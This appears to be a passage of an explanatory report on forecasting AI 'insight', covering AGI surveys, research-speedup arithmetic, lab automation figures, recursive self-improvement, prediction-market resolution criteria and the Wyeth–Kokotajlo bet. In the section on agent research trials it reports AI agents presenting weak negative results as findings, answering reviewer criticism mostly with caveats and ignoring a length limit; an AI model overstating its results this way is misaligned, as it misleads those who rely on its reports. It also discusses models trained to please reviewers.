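| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals at all mainly non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
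| Researchers surveyed in December 2024 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2098 |

These gaps show that forecasts depend heavily on wording and on how high the threshold is, but they don't show how much longer people expect insight to take. The forecasts aren't in order of difficulty, since the institute's AGI needs no physical skills but has a later date than a machine that does every task. The surveys also differ in who was asked, when and how.

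### Disagreement that remains

Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions, from systems that can do most economically valuable work to systems that automate scientific research or transform the economy. They also distinguish when a capability first exists, perhaps inside one company, from when it is widely used and when it affects society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

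Their text shows how easily these definitions get mixed up. Language models drafted most of it and researchers checked it, but one passage still describes the 2023 survey's "every task" question as if it were about doing most professions as well as a typical person. That much lower standard comes from a different survey. If the 2023 survey had used it, a gap of 69 years before full automation would be easy to understand.

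Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain only some of the disagreement about AGI. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still make very different forecasts.

The weighted average helps separate the two sources of disagreement. Suppose Carla gives both readings equal weight and puts the chances at 40% for task ability and 10% for insight. Her forecast is 25%, 30 points below Ana's. Carla would have forecast 37% with Ana's weights, and Ana would have forecast 35% with Carla's. The ambiguity therefore accounts for 12 of the 30 points using Carla's estimates, or 20 using Ana's, and the rest is disagreement about AI.

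A small poll from October 2026 is consistent with this. The technology publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 3.9% thought it impossible. Just over half thought reaching it requires a fundamental discovery.

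With so few respondents, sampling error alone could put the first figure anywhere from about 15% to 31%, and nobody knows how typical they are. "A wide range" is also open to interpretation. Still, giving everyone the same definition didn't bring them close to agreement.

### Survey questions that turn on insight

To find out how much longer people expect insight to take, it is better to compare specific tasks than definitions of AGI. Grace and colleagues asked about 39 tasks, such as folding laundry and building a payment website, and collected around 250 estimates for each. Respondents expected nearly all of them to be feasible within ten years. These six took longer:

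| Task | Years from 2023 to a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world | 12 |
| Replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper | 12 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 |
| Research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper | 19 |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 22 |
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 |

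The two tasks about machine-learning papers are the most useful to compare. Someone replicating a paper already knows what to test and roughly what to expect, but writing a new one requires finding a question and an approach worth pursuing. Respondents expected AI to take seven years longer to reach the second task than the first. That gap is probably the survey's best indication of how much time they allowed for insight, although writing a new paper is also more work in other ways.

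Mathematics had the latest dates, but a late date doesn't always mean that a task needs insight. Only three other tasks had later dates than wiring a house, which is difficult for a machine because of the physical work.

The mathematical forecasts have already proved inaccurate. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize problems, and the proof that Alpöge found with Claude came three years after the survey rather than the forecast 27. Even if Alpöge deserves much of the credit, the respondents overestimated how long it would take AI to make a large contribution to such a proof. They may have underestimated how soon AI would have deep insights. Or they may have assumed that a problem which demands great insight from people would also demand it from a machine, when a machine could rely largely on extensive search and automatic checking.

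Experts disagreed widely about this event as well. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at about 81% or more, and another quarter put it at about 30% or less. Different definitions of intelligence can hardly explain the disagreement, because the question doesn't contain the word.

### How much AI could speed up AI research

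The distinction between task ability and insight matters most for forecasts that AI will speed up AI research. If AI systems help build better systems, which then help build even better ones, progress could become extremely fast. Sarma and colleagues describe a sceptical view that current systems can't make the conceptual leaps needed to invent their successors, so people would still have to make those leaps.

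Let *s* be the share of research time spent on insight that AI doesn't speed up, and let *k* be how many times faster AI makes everything else. The overall gain in speed is:

gain = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

If a research project takes 100 days, 20 of them spent on insight, and AI makes the rest of the work 50 times as fast, the other 80 days shrink to 1.6. The project then takes 21.6 days, so research is about 4.6 times as fast. Computer scientists use the same calculation, called Amdahl's law, to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster.

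Doubling *k* to 100 raises the gain only to 4.8, and even an infinitely fast AI couldn't raise it above 5. Changing *s* has a much larger effect. With *k* at 50, the gain is about 14 if insight takes 5% of the time, and about 2 if it takes half. Two forecasters who agree completely about AI's task ability can therefore expect very different rates of progress if they assume different values of *s*.

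Nobody has measured *s*, and there is little reason to think it is fixed. If AI doubled the speed of the insight work in the example, the gain would rise from 4.6 to 8.6. But *s* could also grow. Researchers tend to find the easiest ideas first, so later advances may take more insight. They also get ideas while debugging code or looking through failed experiments, and might have fewer if AI did that work.

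### Two attempts at a research question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can handle the parts of research that go beyond engineering. The researchers took the main questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent that used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, extra computing for experiments and full internet access, but couldn't look up the answers because the findings weren't online. The papers' original authors then graded the results as if they were reviewing for a leading conference.

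The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. A second test on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had similar problems.

The agents seem to have had more difficulty carrying out the research than coming up with ideas. They proposed approaches very similar to those of the human authors, and one of the papers got 3 out of 4 for originality. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, then treated weak negative results as real findings. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

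Knowing whether an experiment can settle a question is part of what makes an idea productive, so these failures support the view that some of the research still depends on human judgement. The agents also used less than half of their budget and ignored a limit on the length of the paper. These failures look much more ordinary, and better training or instructions might fix them, so not everything the agents did badly should count as part of *s*.

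The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems and plan to repeat the test with newer models. Two papers are also too few to show how often agents fail.

### The laboratories' own figures

AI companies publish figures that sound much more impressive. Anthropic rates research work on a scale from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (full AI autonomy). *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that the share AI carries out with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that AI at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work. In November, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase.

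OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* notes that by November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every human workday.

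These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much of that work requires insight. Claude could write all of Anthropic's code while people had every important idea. OpenAI's definition of an intern leaves the choice of research priorities to people, so a company can reach that milestone without automating that choice.

The figure of 5.7 is some evidence against a high estimate of *s*. If a fifth of all research work had to be human insight, one day of insight would support only four days of other work, and OpenAI would have more AI labour than it could use. OpenAI could use all 5.7 days productively only if *s* were at most about 15%. This assumes that an AI workday is worth as much as a human one and that OpenAI wastes no AI labour, and both assumptions are doubtful.

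Another of Anthropic's tests comes closer to measuring insight because it compares AI's research decisions with those of human researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude models released in 2025 beat the humans 50% of the time, and that Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026. This is evidence that *s* is falling. But choosing well at one point in a project is easier than keeping a whole project on course, which the agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues failed to do.

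### Whether the gains feed on themselves

A single gain in speed, even a large one, doesn't produce an explosion of progress. For that, each improvement in AI has to speed up research enough to bring about the next improvement even sooner. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration if it could continue without additional researchers or computing. They derive a condition for it by multiplying three quantities:

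(return on research) × (extra research effort per unit of capability) × (extra capability per unit of efficiency) > 1

They estimate the first at about 1, because research inputs and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both been roughly tripling each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (see section 3), which rises by about 6.5 points when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient, so they put the third at 6.5. The second must therefore be above 1/6.5, which means that a model scoring one point higher would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

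The second quantity is the hardest to measure. Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive, and Claude's score had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. A fourfold gain spread evenly over those points is about 9% per point. On these figures, the feedback isn't strong enough to sustain itself, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated their gain. But they also think the benefit per point has been growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

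Under the formula for research speed, if *s* stayed at 20%, the total gain could never exceed a factor of 5. Researchers who were already four times as productive could improve by only another 25%, and at 15% per point, a rise of less than two points would take them to that limit. A self-sustaining acceleration could therefore last only if AI also reduced the share of work that needs human insight.

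Cunningham and colleagues consider a similar possibility, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but remains weak at what they call vision or taste. Progress might then come in spurts. If AI improved only one of two necessary parts of the training process, the other would eventually take up nearly all the cost and progress would stall. They think a fast acceleration in the near term is more likely in narrow, easily checked abilities than in abilities of every kind. The forecast "AI will cause an intelligence explosion" could therefore be true if "intelligence" means those narrow abilities but false if it means abilities of every kind.

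### Can cheap experiments replace insight?

A serious objection to treating insight as a fixed obstacle is that researchers can replace it with trial and error. A researcher who lacks a good idea of which experiment to run can run a thousand and see what works. If AI makes experiments cheap enough, this may be faster than waiting for a good idea.

When AI does ordinary work 50 times as fast, replacing a day of insight with experiments saves time as long as the experiments would take fewer than 50 days at human speed. If they would take ten, the 20 days of insight in the earlier example become 200 days of experiments, which AI finishes in four. Without having any insights, AI then completes the whole project in 5.6 days instead of 21.6, a speedup of about 18 times instead of 4.6.

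Some results support this view. Kirgis and colleagues cite projects in which AI agents beat human experts at speeding up the training of a small language model and at using weaker models to train stronger ones. In both cases, a program could score every attempt. Cunningham and colleagues add that a system that only optimizes its benchmark scores might discover something much more widely useful, such as an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples.

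The first difficulty is that somebody has to choose what to measure. A search can find the fastest way to train a model, but it can't determine whether speed is the right goal. The agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues had no score to improve, and they couldn't tell that their results fell short of answering the question.

Experiments also need computer chips, and AI researchers who work 50 times as fast don't have 50 times as many chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 already went to experiments. If a shortage of chips limited AI to running experiments five times as fast, the 200 days of experiments would take 40 days, twice as long as the insight they replaced.

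Small experiments may also miss some of the best ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that better algorithms have raised efficiency by a factor of about 1.5 a year in small models and 2.5 a year in the largest. Some improvements evidently help large models much more than small ones, so a company could run a thousand small experiments and still reject them. Finding these improvements takes large experiments, and a company can afford only a few, so it needs a good reason to expect an idea to work before testing it.

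## Turning a dispute about intelligence into a testable claim

When two people disagree about whether AI will outthink scientists, they may disagree about AI, about what "intelligent" means, or about both. One way to find out is to repeat the argument without using the word.

### Banning the word

The philosopher David Chalmers describes this method in "Verbal Disputes" (2011). He calls a dispute verbal if it arises only because the two sides mean different things by some word. To test for this, they stop using the word and look for a sentence that they still disagree about and that was part of the original dispute. If they can't find one, the dispute was probably verbal.

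Eliezer Yudkowsky had recommended much the same thing in "Taboo Your Words" (2008), named after a party game in which players describe a word without saying it. He applies the method to the old question of whether a tree that falls in a deserted forest makes a sound. Without the word "sound", one person says that the air vibrates and the other says that nobody hears anything, and they have nothing left to argue about. He warns against simply substituting a new word for the old one, so someone who gives up "intelligent" can't switch to "really understands".

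Suppose Dora says that GPT-6 Astra isn't intelligent and Emil says that it is. When they stop using the word, Dora says that the model only applies methods people have already invented, and Emil replies that it solved two of the 68 open problems in Epoch's Erdős set. Dora accepts this, and both think the solutions used known techniques, so they agree about everything the model has done. But Dora also says that no such system will soon give mathematicians a technique they didn't already have, while Emil expects one to do so within two years.

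They can test this by asking, for example, whether other mathematicians will have published at least five papers by the end of 2028 that use a technique an AI system introduced. If Emil gives this a 70% chance and Dora 10%, they have found a factual disagreement. If both say 40%, they should look for another prediction that divides them. If they never find one, they were only arguing about a word.

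Chalmers also suggests giving each meaning its own name. Cole Wyeth, the LLM sceptic from section 5, was willing to count the proof of an open conjecture as an insight. Another LessWrong user replied that such proofs would only make LLMs good theorem provers, and that automating research depended on whether they could come up with new concepts. If we call the proof "insight 1" and the new concept "insight 2", both users can agree that AI might achieve insight 1 without insight 2. They can then discuss whether AI research could run without people if AI had only insight 1.

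Chalmers recognises that the method has a limit, since some concepts may be so basic that nobody can restate them in other terms. If Dora believes that a system without consciousness cannot be intelligent, whatever it does, then no prediction about its behaviour will express her view. But her view then also gives her no reason to expect AI to achieve less.

### What a testable claim has to fix

Forecasters call the written rules for judging a prediction its resolution criteria. *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, compares them to small print and notes that people who foresee an event correctly can still lose their bets on a technicality. A claim about what AI can do has to settle at least seven things:

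| Part | What it settles | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Which model, with which tools and how much human help | A person has the idea and the model gets the credit |
| Range of tasks | Which problems, and who picks them | Each side picks problems that suit its case |
| Comparison group | Which people the system has to match | "Human level" could mean an average adult or a Nobel laureate |
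| Threshold | How much better, and how often | One lucky success counts as superiority |
| Budget | How much time and money, and how many attempts | Nobody hears about a thousand failures |
| Judge | Who decides, and what they know about the source | Developers mark their own work |
| Date | When the system must exist, and when the result must be in | "By 2028" could mean the start or the end of the year |

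Good criteria can be short. On the prediction site Manifold, *Best AI time horizon by February 2026, per METR?* asked for the highest 50% time horizon that METR had reported by 30 April 2026 for any model released by 28 February. The later date gave METR time to test the models. The question left the tasks, the comparison group and the budget to METR, so anyone who bet on it also accepted METR's choices.

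In an older bet, described in Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, two forecasters would win if at most one of a list of achievements had occurred by the end of 2025. The list included a robot that could wash dishes and put them away without breaking any, in less than 120% of the time an average person takes. It also included a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which counted only if the questions clearly hadn't been in the training data.

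Companies' forecasts are rarely so exact. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines Anthropic's prediction that "powerful AI" would arrive by then. The post had to define the term more precisely before it could estimate the probability, at about 6%. It gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but says it would have been better if the company had also made intermediate predictions that people could check sooner.

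### Three questions in place of one

"AI will be smarter than top scientists by 2028" leaves all seven parts at least partly open. Here is one way to turn it into three questions, with the figures chosen only as examples:

| | Task ability | Judged ideas | Verified discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | One AI system with no human help | The same | The same |
| Range of tasks | 200 unpublished problems with known answers, in four sciences | Research proposals on 20 open questions | 100 open problems, listed in advance |
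| Comparison group | 40 winners of major prizes, ten from each science | The same | The same, with their usual teams |
| Threshold | A higher score than the best scientist in each field | A higher average rating than 36 of the 40, after other researchers have tested the proposals | At least five confirmed solutions, and more than any of the 40 |
| Budget | Eight hours per problem | One week and three proposals per question | One year and $1 million |
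| Judge | An answer key | Specialists who don't know who wrote which proposal | Proof-checking software or two independent laboratories |
| Date | Results by the end of 2028 | Proposals by the end of 2027, ratings a year later | Solutions by the end of 2028, confirmation by the end of 2030 |

Few prize winners would sit such an exam, so anyone running it would probably have to use less famous specialists and disclose this. Forecasters would still have to give three probabilities, perhaps 80%, 35% and 20%, instead of a single probability for the original sentence.

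System A from section 1, which solves set problems and proposes nothing, might pass the first test but would fail the second. The third test is closest to what people hope for when they talk about AI scientists, but it takes the longest to judge. It also doesn't distinguish a deep idea from a very large search. Telling them apart would require something like the hint test in section 6.

### The bet between Wyeth and Kokotajlo

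In an exchange in 2025, Wyeth predicted that there would be no superhuman AI engineers before 2030, and added that even this prediction needed a more exact definition. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, put the chance of superhuman AI coders by mid-2028 at 50%. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent before 2030. Kokotajlo asked for a disagreement that events would settle before 2027, and suggested the question of whether METR's time horizon would level off over the following year or grow at least fourfold.

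They settled on a threshold of eight hours. Kokotajlo bet that a model would reach it on METR's benchmark by 2027, and Wyeth bet that none would. "By 2027" is ambiguous, a problem noted in the table of seven parts, but the ambiguity didn't end up mattering.

Wyeth expected progress to stall between 4 and 16 hours. He thought that longer problems would require a model to build a new understanding of the problem as it worked, and that LLMs couldn't do this. The bet was therefore partly about insight, although its terms mentioned only hours. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a forum post from the same debate, argues that important new ideas tend to take at least a month to invent, and perhaps as long as a PhD thesis, so AI would need a horizon at least that long to match human thinkers.

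*tdko s shortform* on LessWrong reports that METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. Reaching eight hours would take about 1.8 more doublings. At METR's original estimate of one doubling every seven months, horizons would have passed eight hours about a year after GPT-5's release in August 2025. Wyeth was therefore betting that the trend would break. By December 2025 he was less sure, and wrote that straight-line trends like METR's had kept holding.

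In February 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 14.5 hours, which it later corrected to 12. Wyeth conceded the bet, which both men had hoped Kokotajlo would lose. He wrote that he had expected for a couple of months to lose, but that the score still surprised him. *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a post by a METR staff member, also describes software forecasts made on 14 January that looked much too conservative a month later. At Kokotajlo's request, Wyeth paid the money to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in poverty.

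Neither METR's correction nor its check on the shape of the curve, which lowered the estimate to 9 hours (see section 3), would have changed the result. But the bet depended on METR's best estimate, and such estimates are very uncertain. If the estimate had been 8.5 hours, Kokotajlo would still have won, but the evidence that he was right would have been much weaker.

### What the result refuted

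Wyeth predicted a stall on the grounds that software tasks that take many hours require new understanding and that LLMs can't form it. Opus 4.6's score is strong evidence that at least one of these claims is wrong, but it doesn't show which.

A commenter had pointed this out before the result. He wrote that where a person needs a new model of a problem, an LLM may be able to retrieve a template, a solution pattern it learned in training. He thought nobody knew how long a task would have to be before this stopped working, and suggested it might be a week, a month, more than a year or never. In the extreme case, LLMs would handle year-long projects but still only solve problems that lay between ones people had already solved.

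How much the result should change someone's mind about insight depends on how plausible this reply is. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* offers a simple rule for such cases. Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about how abruptly AI would advance, and they reduced the dispute to whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this a chance of 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. If it happened, anyone who had trusted the two equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano (16/8). If it didn't, they should trust Christiano only about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky (92/84). The post later adds that this depends on how one wants to assign weights.

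The same rule works for the eight-hour bet. Someone might start out believing there is a 20% chance that LLMs can form new understanding and, if they can, a 90% chance that they will pass eight hours.

- If she agreed with Wyeth that LLMs without this ability had only a 10% chance of passing, her 20% should rise to 69%.
- If she thought templates gave such LLMs a 60% chance, it should rise only to 27%.

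In late 2025, Wyeth wrote that LLMs had still produced no very convincing original insights, but that if forced to guess, he thought they were coming. After losing the bet, he considered very short timelines more likely than not and began moving to research that would pay off sooner, though he said METR's measure was not his only or main reason. He was right not to treat the score as proof of insight, because it was about 3.8 doublings short of a working month, the minimum that *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* gives for an important new idea. If horizons kept doubling every 131 days, METR's estimate from January 2026, they would reach a working month in mid-2027.

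Even then, a month-long horizon might reveal little about AI's ability to come up with new ideas. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on some software tasks that are easy to check and need little new thinking. It predicted a 90% horizon of only hours or days on the same tasks.

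To test Wyeth's underlying idea, researchers would need to hold task length fixed and vary how unfamiliar the tasks are. They could pair software tasks that each take a skilled person 12 hours, one with a standard solution and the other built on rules the solver has to work out. If a model completed half of the first kind and hardly any of the second, the template explanation would look strong. If it did about equally well on both, Wyeth's doubts about new understanding would be much harder to defend.

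### Altman's forecast for 2026

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a forecast about insight itself. In "The Gentle Singularity" (June 2025), he wrote that 2026 would probably bring "systems that can figure out novel insights". He gave no criteria, and the evidence up to November 2026 gives different answers under different rules:

| Scoring rule | Result |
|---|---|
| An AI system supplies at least one new and correct idea that specialists value | True: the main step in Price's Erdős problem is enough |
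| The first such idea appears in 2026 | Unclear, because people had claimed examples in 2025 |
| A system solves at least 10% of a fixed set of open problems on a fixed budget | Not on Epoch's set, where GPT-6 Astra solved about 3% |
| A system chooses an important question as well as answering it | No clear case, since people chose the best-known problems |
| Other researchers use the idea to solve further problems | Too early to say |

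The first rule is closest to what Altman wrote, and he was right by that rule, but it is also the easiest to satisfy. Anyone who thought LLMs had already had a few insights by June 2025 would have considered the forecast almost certain and learned little from its success. The third rule is a better measure of what scientists can rely on, but its 10% threshold is arbitrary, and the forecast would be true if the threshold were 2%.

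"Probably" also needs a number. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If Altman meant 60%, his score is 0.16 under a rule that makes the forecast true and 0.36 under one that makes it false. If he meant 90%, the two scores are 0.01 and 0.81. Without a number, he can't earn much credit for confidence or lose much for overconfidence.

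### The AGI clause

Banning a word is harder when it appears in a contract. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said the money would support its work on AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI later explained that Microsoft's licence covered only pre-AGI technology, and that its own board would decide when AGI had arrived.

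Of the seven parts, this specifies only who the judge is with any precision. That judge had an interest in the result, because declaring AGI would have freed OpenAI from obligations to a major investor. The definition doesn't specify how much work counts as "most", which humans the system must outperform or how much it may cost to run.

The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had privately agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. Accountants could check the profits, but the test has little to do with intelligence. A company might pass by selling a useful system that never had an original idea, and a system with brilliant ideas in pure mathematics might never earn anything.

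OpenAI and Microsoft announced a new agreement on 28 October 2025. If OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI, an independent panel of experts must now verify the claim. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products run through 2032 and include models developed after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods last until the panel verifies AGI or until 2030, whichever comes first. The announcement gave no criteria for verifying AGI, and Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asks how the experts will decide.

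The agreement therefore replaced a judge who had a stake in the outcome with an independent one, but left most of the definition open. It tied some of the rights to the end of 2032 instead, which is a better solution because lawyers can verify a date without defining intelligence.

### Did the Wright brothers need a definition?

This effort may seem unnecessary. *What is intelligence?* (Vastola, 2025) reports a talk in which Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher who helped invent diffusion models, the method behind many image generators, compared intelligence to flight. The Wright brothers went from flying tens of feet in 1903 to tens of miles within a few years, and planes played a major role in the First World War about a decade later. The brothers never needed an exact definition of flying. People could argue that their clumsy machines didn't really fly as birds do, but anyone could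 see that the machines were improving. On this view, we can also see AI improving without an exact definition of intelligence.

This is a good answer to people who dismiss each new result because nobody has defined intelligence. Vastola calls it reasonable but still wants a working definition, because trying to be precise helps separate questions we can act on from purely philosophical ones.

The history of flight also shows why measurement is useful. People could see that planes were improving because they could measure distance, time in the air and speed, and nobody disputed those measures. When the US Army invited bids for a flying machine in December 1907, it didn't define flight, but it required a machine that could carry two people, average 40 miles an hour and stay up for at least an hour.

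We have no unit for insight as we have miles for flight distance. AI solves more open problems than it did in 2024, and we can call that progress without defining insight. But whether AI will produce new theories as well as it proves theorems is a question about two kinds of progress, and a general impression of improvement can't separate them. A better comparison might be asking in 1905 whether planes would ever hover like hummingbirds. Longer flights were weak evidence about that, and the solution turned out to be a different machine, the helicopter.

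### When developers train towards the measure

A second objection is that a precise test gives developers a target, and a measure tends to become less useful once people aim at it. Economists call this Goodhart's law. Suppose a model's score on a test rises from 60 to 90 after its developer trains it on similar questions, but its score on a new test of equal difficulty rises only from 60 to 70. About a third of the improvement is general, and the rest is specific to the old test.

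Wyeth also thought METR's time horizon was close to the last thing he wanted AI companies to train for, because it rewards working independently for a long time on tasks relevant to improving AI. A METR researcher, speaking personally, replied that the companies were already pursuing such abilities and showed little sign of using METR's measure to plan that work. METR also keeps many of its tasks private so that developers can't train on them, though they can still train on similar ones.

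The objection applies to all three questions that replaced "smarter than top scientists", but most strongly to the one about task ability, because developers can produce unlimited practice problems. New test problems help, and so does a clause like the one that excluded Olympiad problems from the training data.

Reviewers' ratings of ideas can also mislead, because a developer can train a model to write what reviewers like. Wyeth suspected in early 2025 that companies were mainly making LLMs seem smart to the people who used them most. In section 5, AI proposals impressed reviewers more before the experiments than after them. Training a model to please reviewers could produce the same pattern, although the cause in that case was probably selection. Rating ideas only after someone has tested them removes much of the reward for sounding clever.

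Verified discoveries are the safest of the three. If a developer trains a model to prove open conjectures and it succeeds, mathematicians have the proofs whatever the developer's motives. The developer could still inflate the count with easy problems that nobody had bothered to solve, so someone else should list the problems in advance.

### Moving the goalposts

People often raise their standards for intelligence after a machine meets them. According to Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that they do this to keep humans special. When GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test in 2025, hardly anyone took much notice. Vastola complains about people who define intelligence as whatever AI can't do yet. Under that definition, the claim that AI isn't intelligent can never turn out false, so it predicts nothing.

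But people can also discover that a test was a poor proxy for what they cared about. In 1979, for example, Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might be bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue, which could do nothing but play chess, beat the world champion in 1997. After that, it was reasonable to stop treating skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence in machines, even if it still is one in people (see section 1).

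To tell the two apart, we can ask what the old test was supposed to predict, and whether the system that passed it fails at that. A critic who can name such a failure has learned something about the test. The criticism is also more credible if it predates the result. Ned Block objected to the Turing test in 1981, more than forty years before GPT-4.5, and Thomas Wolf said in March 2025 that an unusually elegant proof wouldn't count as the kind of breakthrough he meant. Neither can be accused of inventing his standard to avoid admitting defeat. Someone who changes a test should still record that the system passed the old one, and should publish the new one before anyone tries a system on it.

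Some cases are harder to classify. In September 2025 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that GPT-5 had supplied a key technical step in one of his proofs, after about half an hour of wrong answers and corrections. He said he would have called the step clever if a student had suggested it. Wyeth wondered whether he should admit that his claim about insights was wrong. He was less impressed after Aaronson added that the trick should have been obvious, and that a person had found a better one, which also solved a problem the paper had left open.

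This could be evasion, but Wyeth had learned something new about how hard the step was. We can test this fairly by asking whether he would have thought less of a student's work for the same reason.
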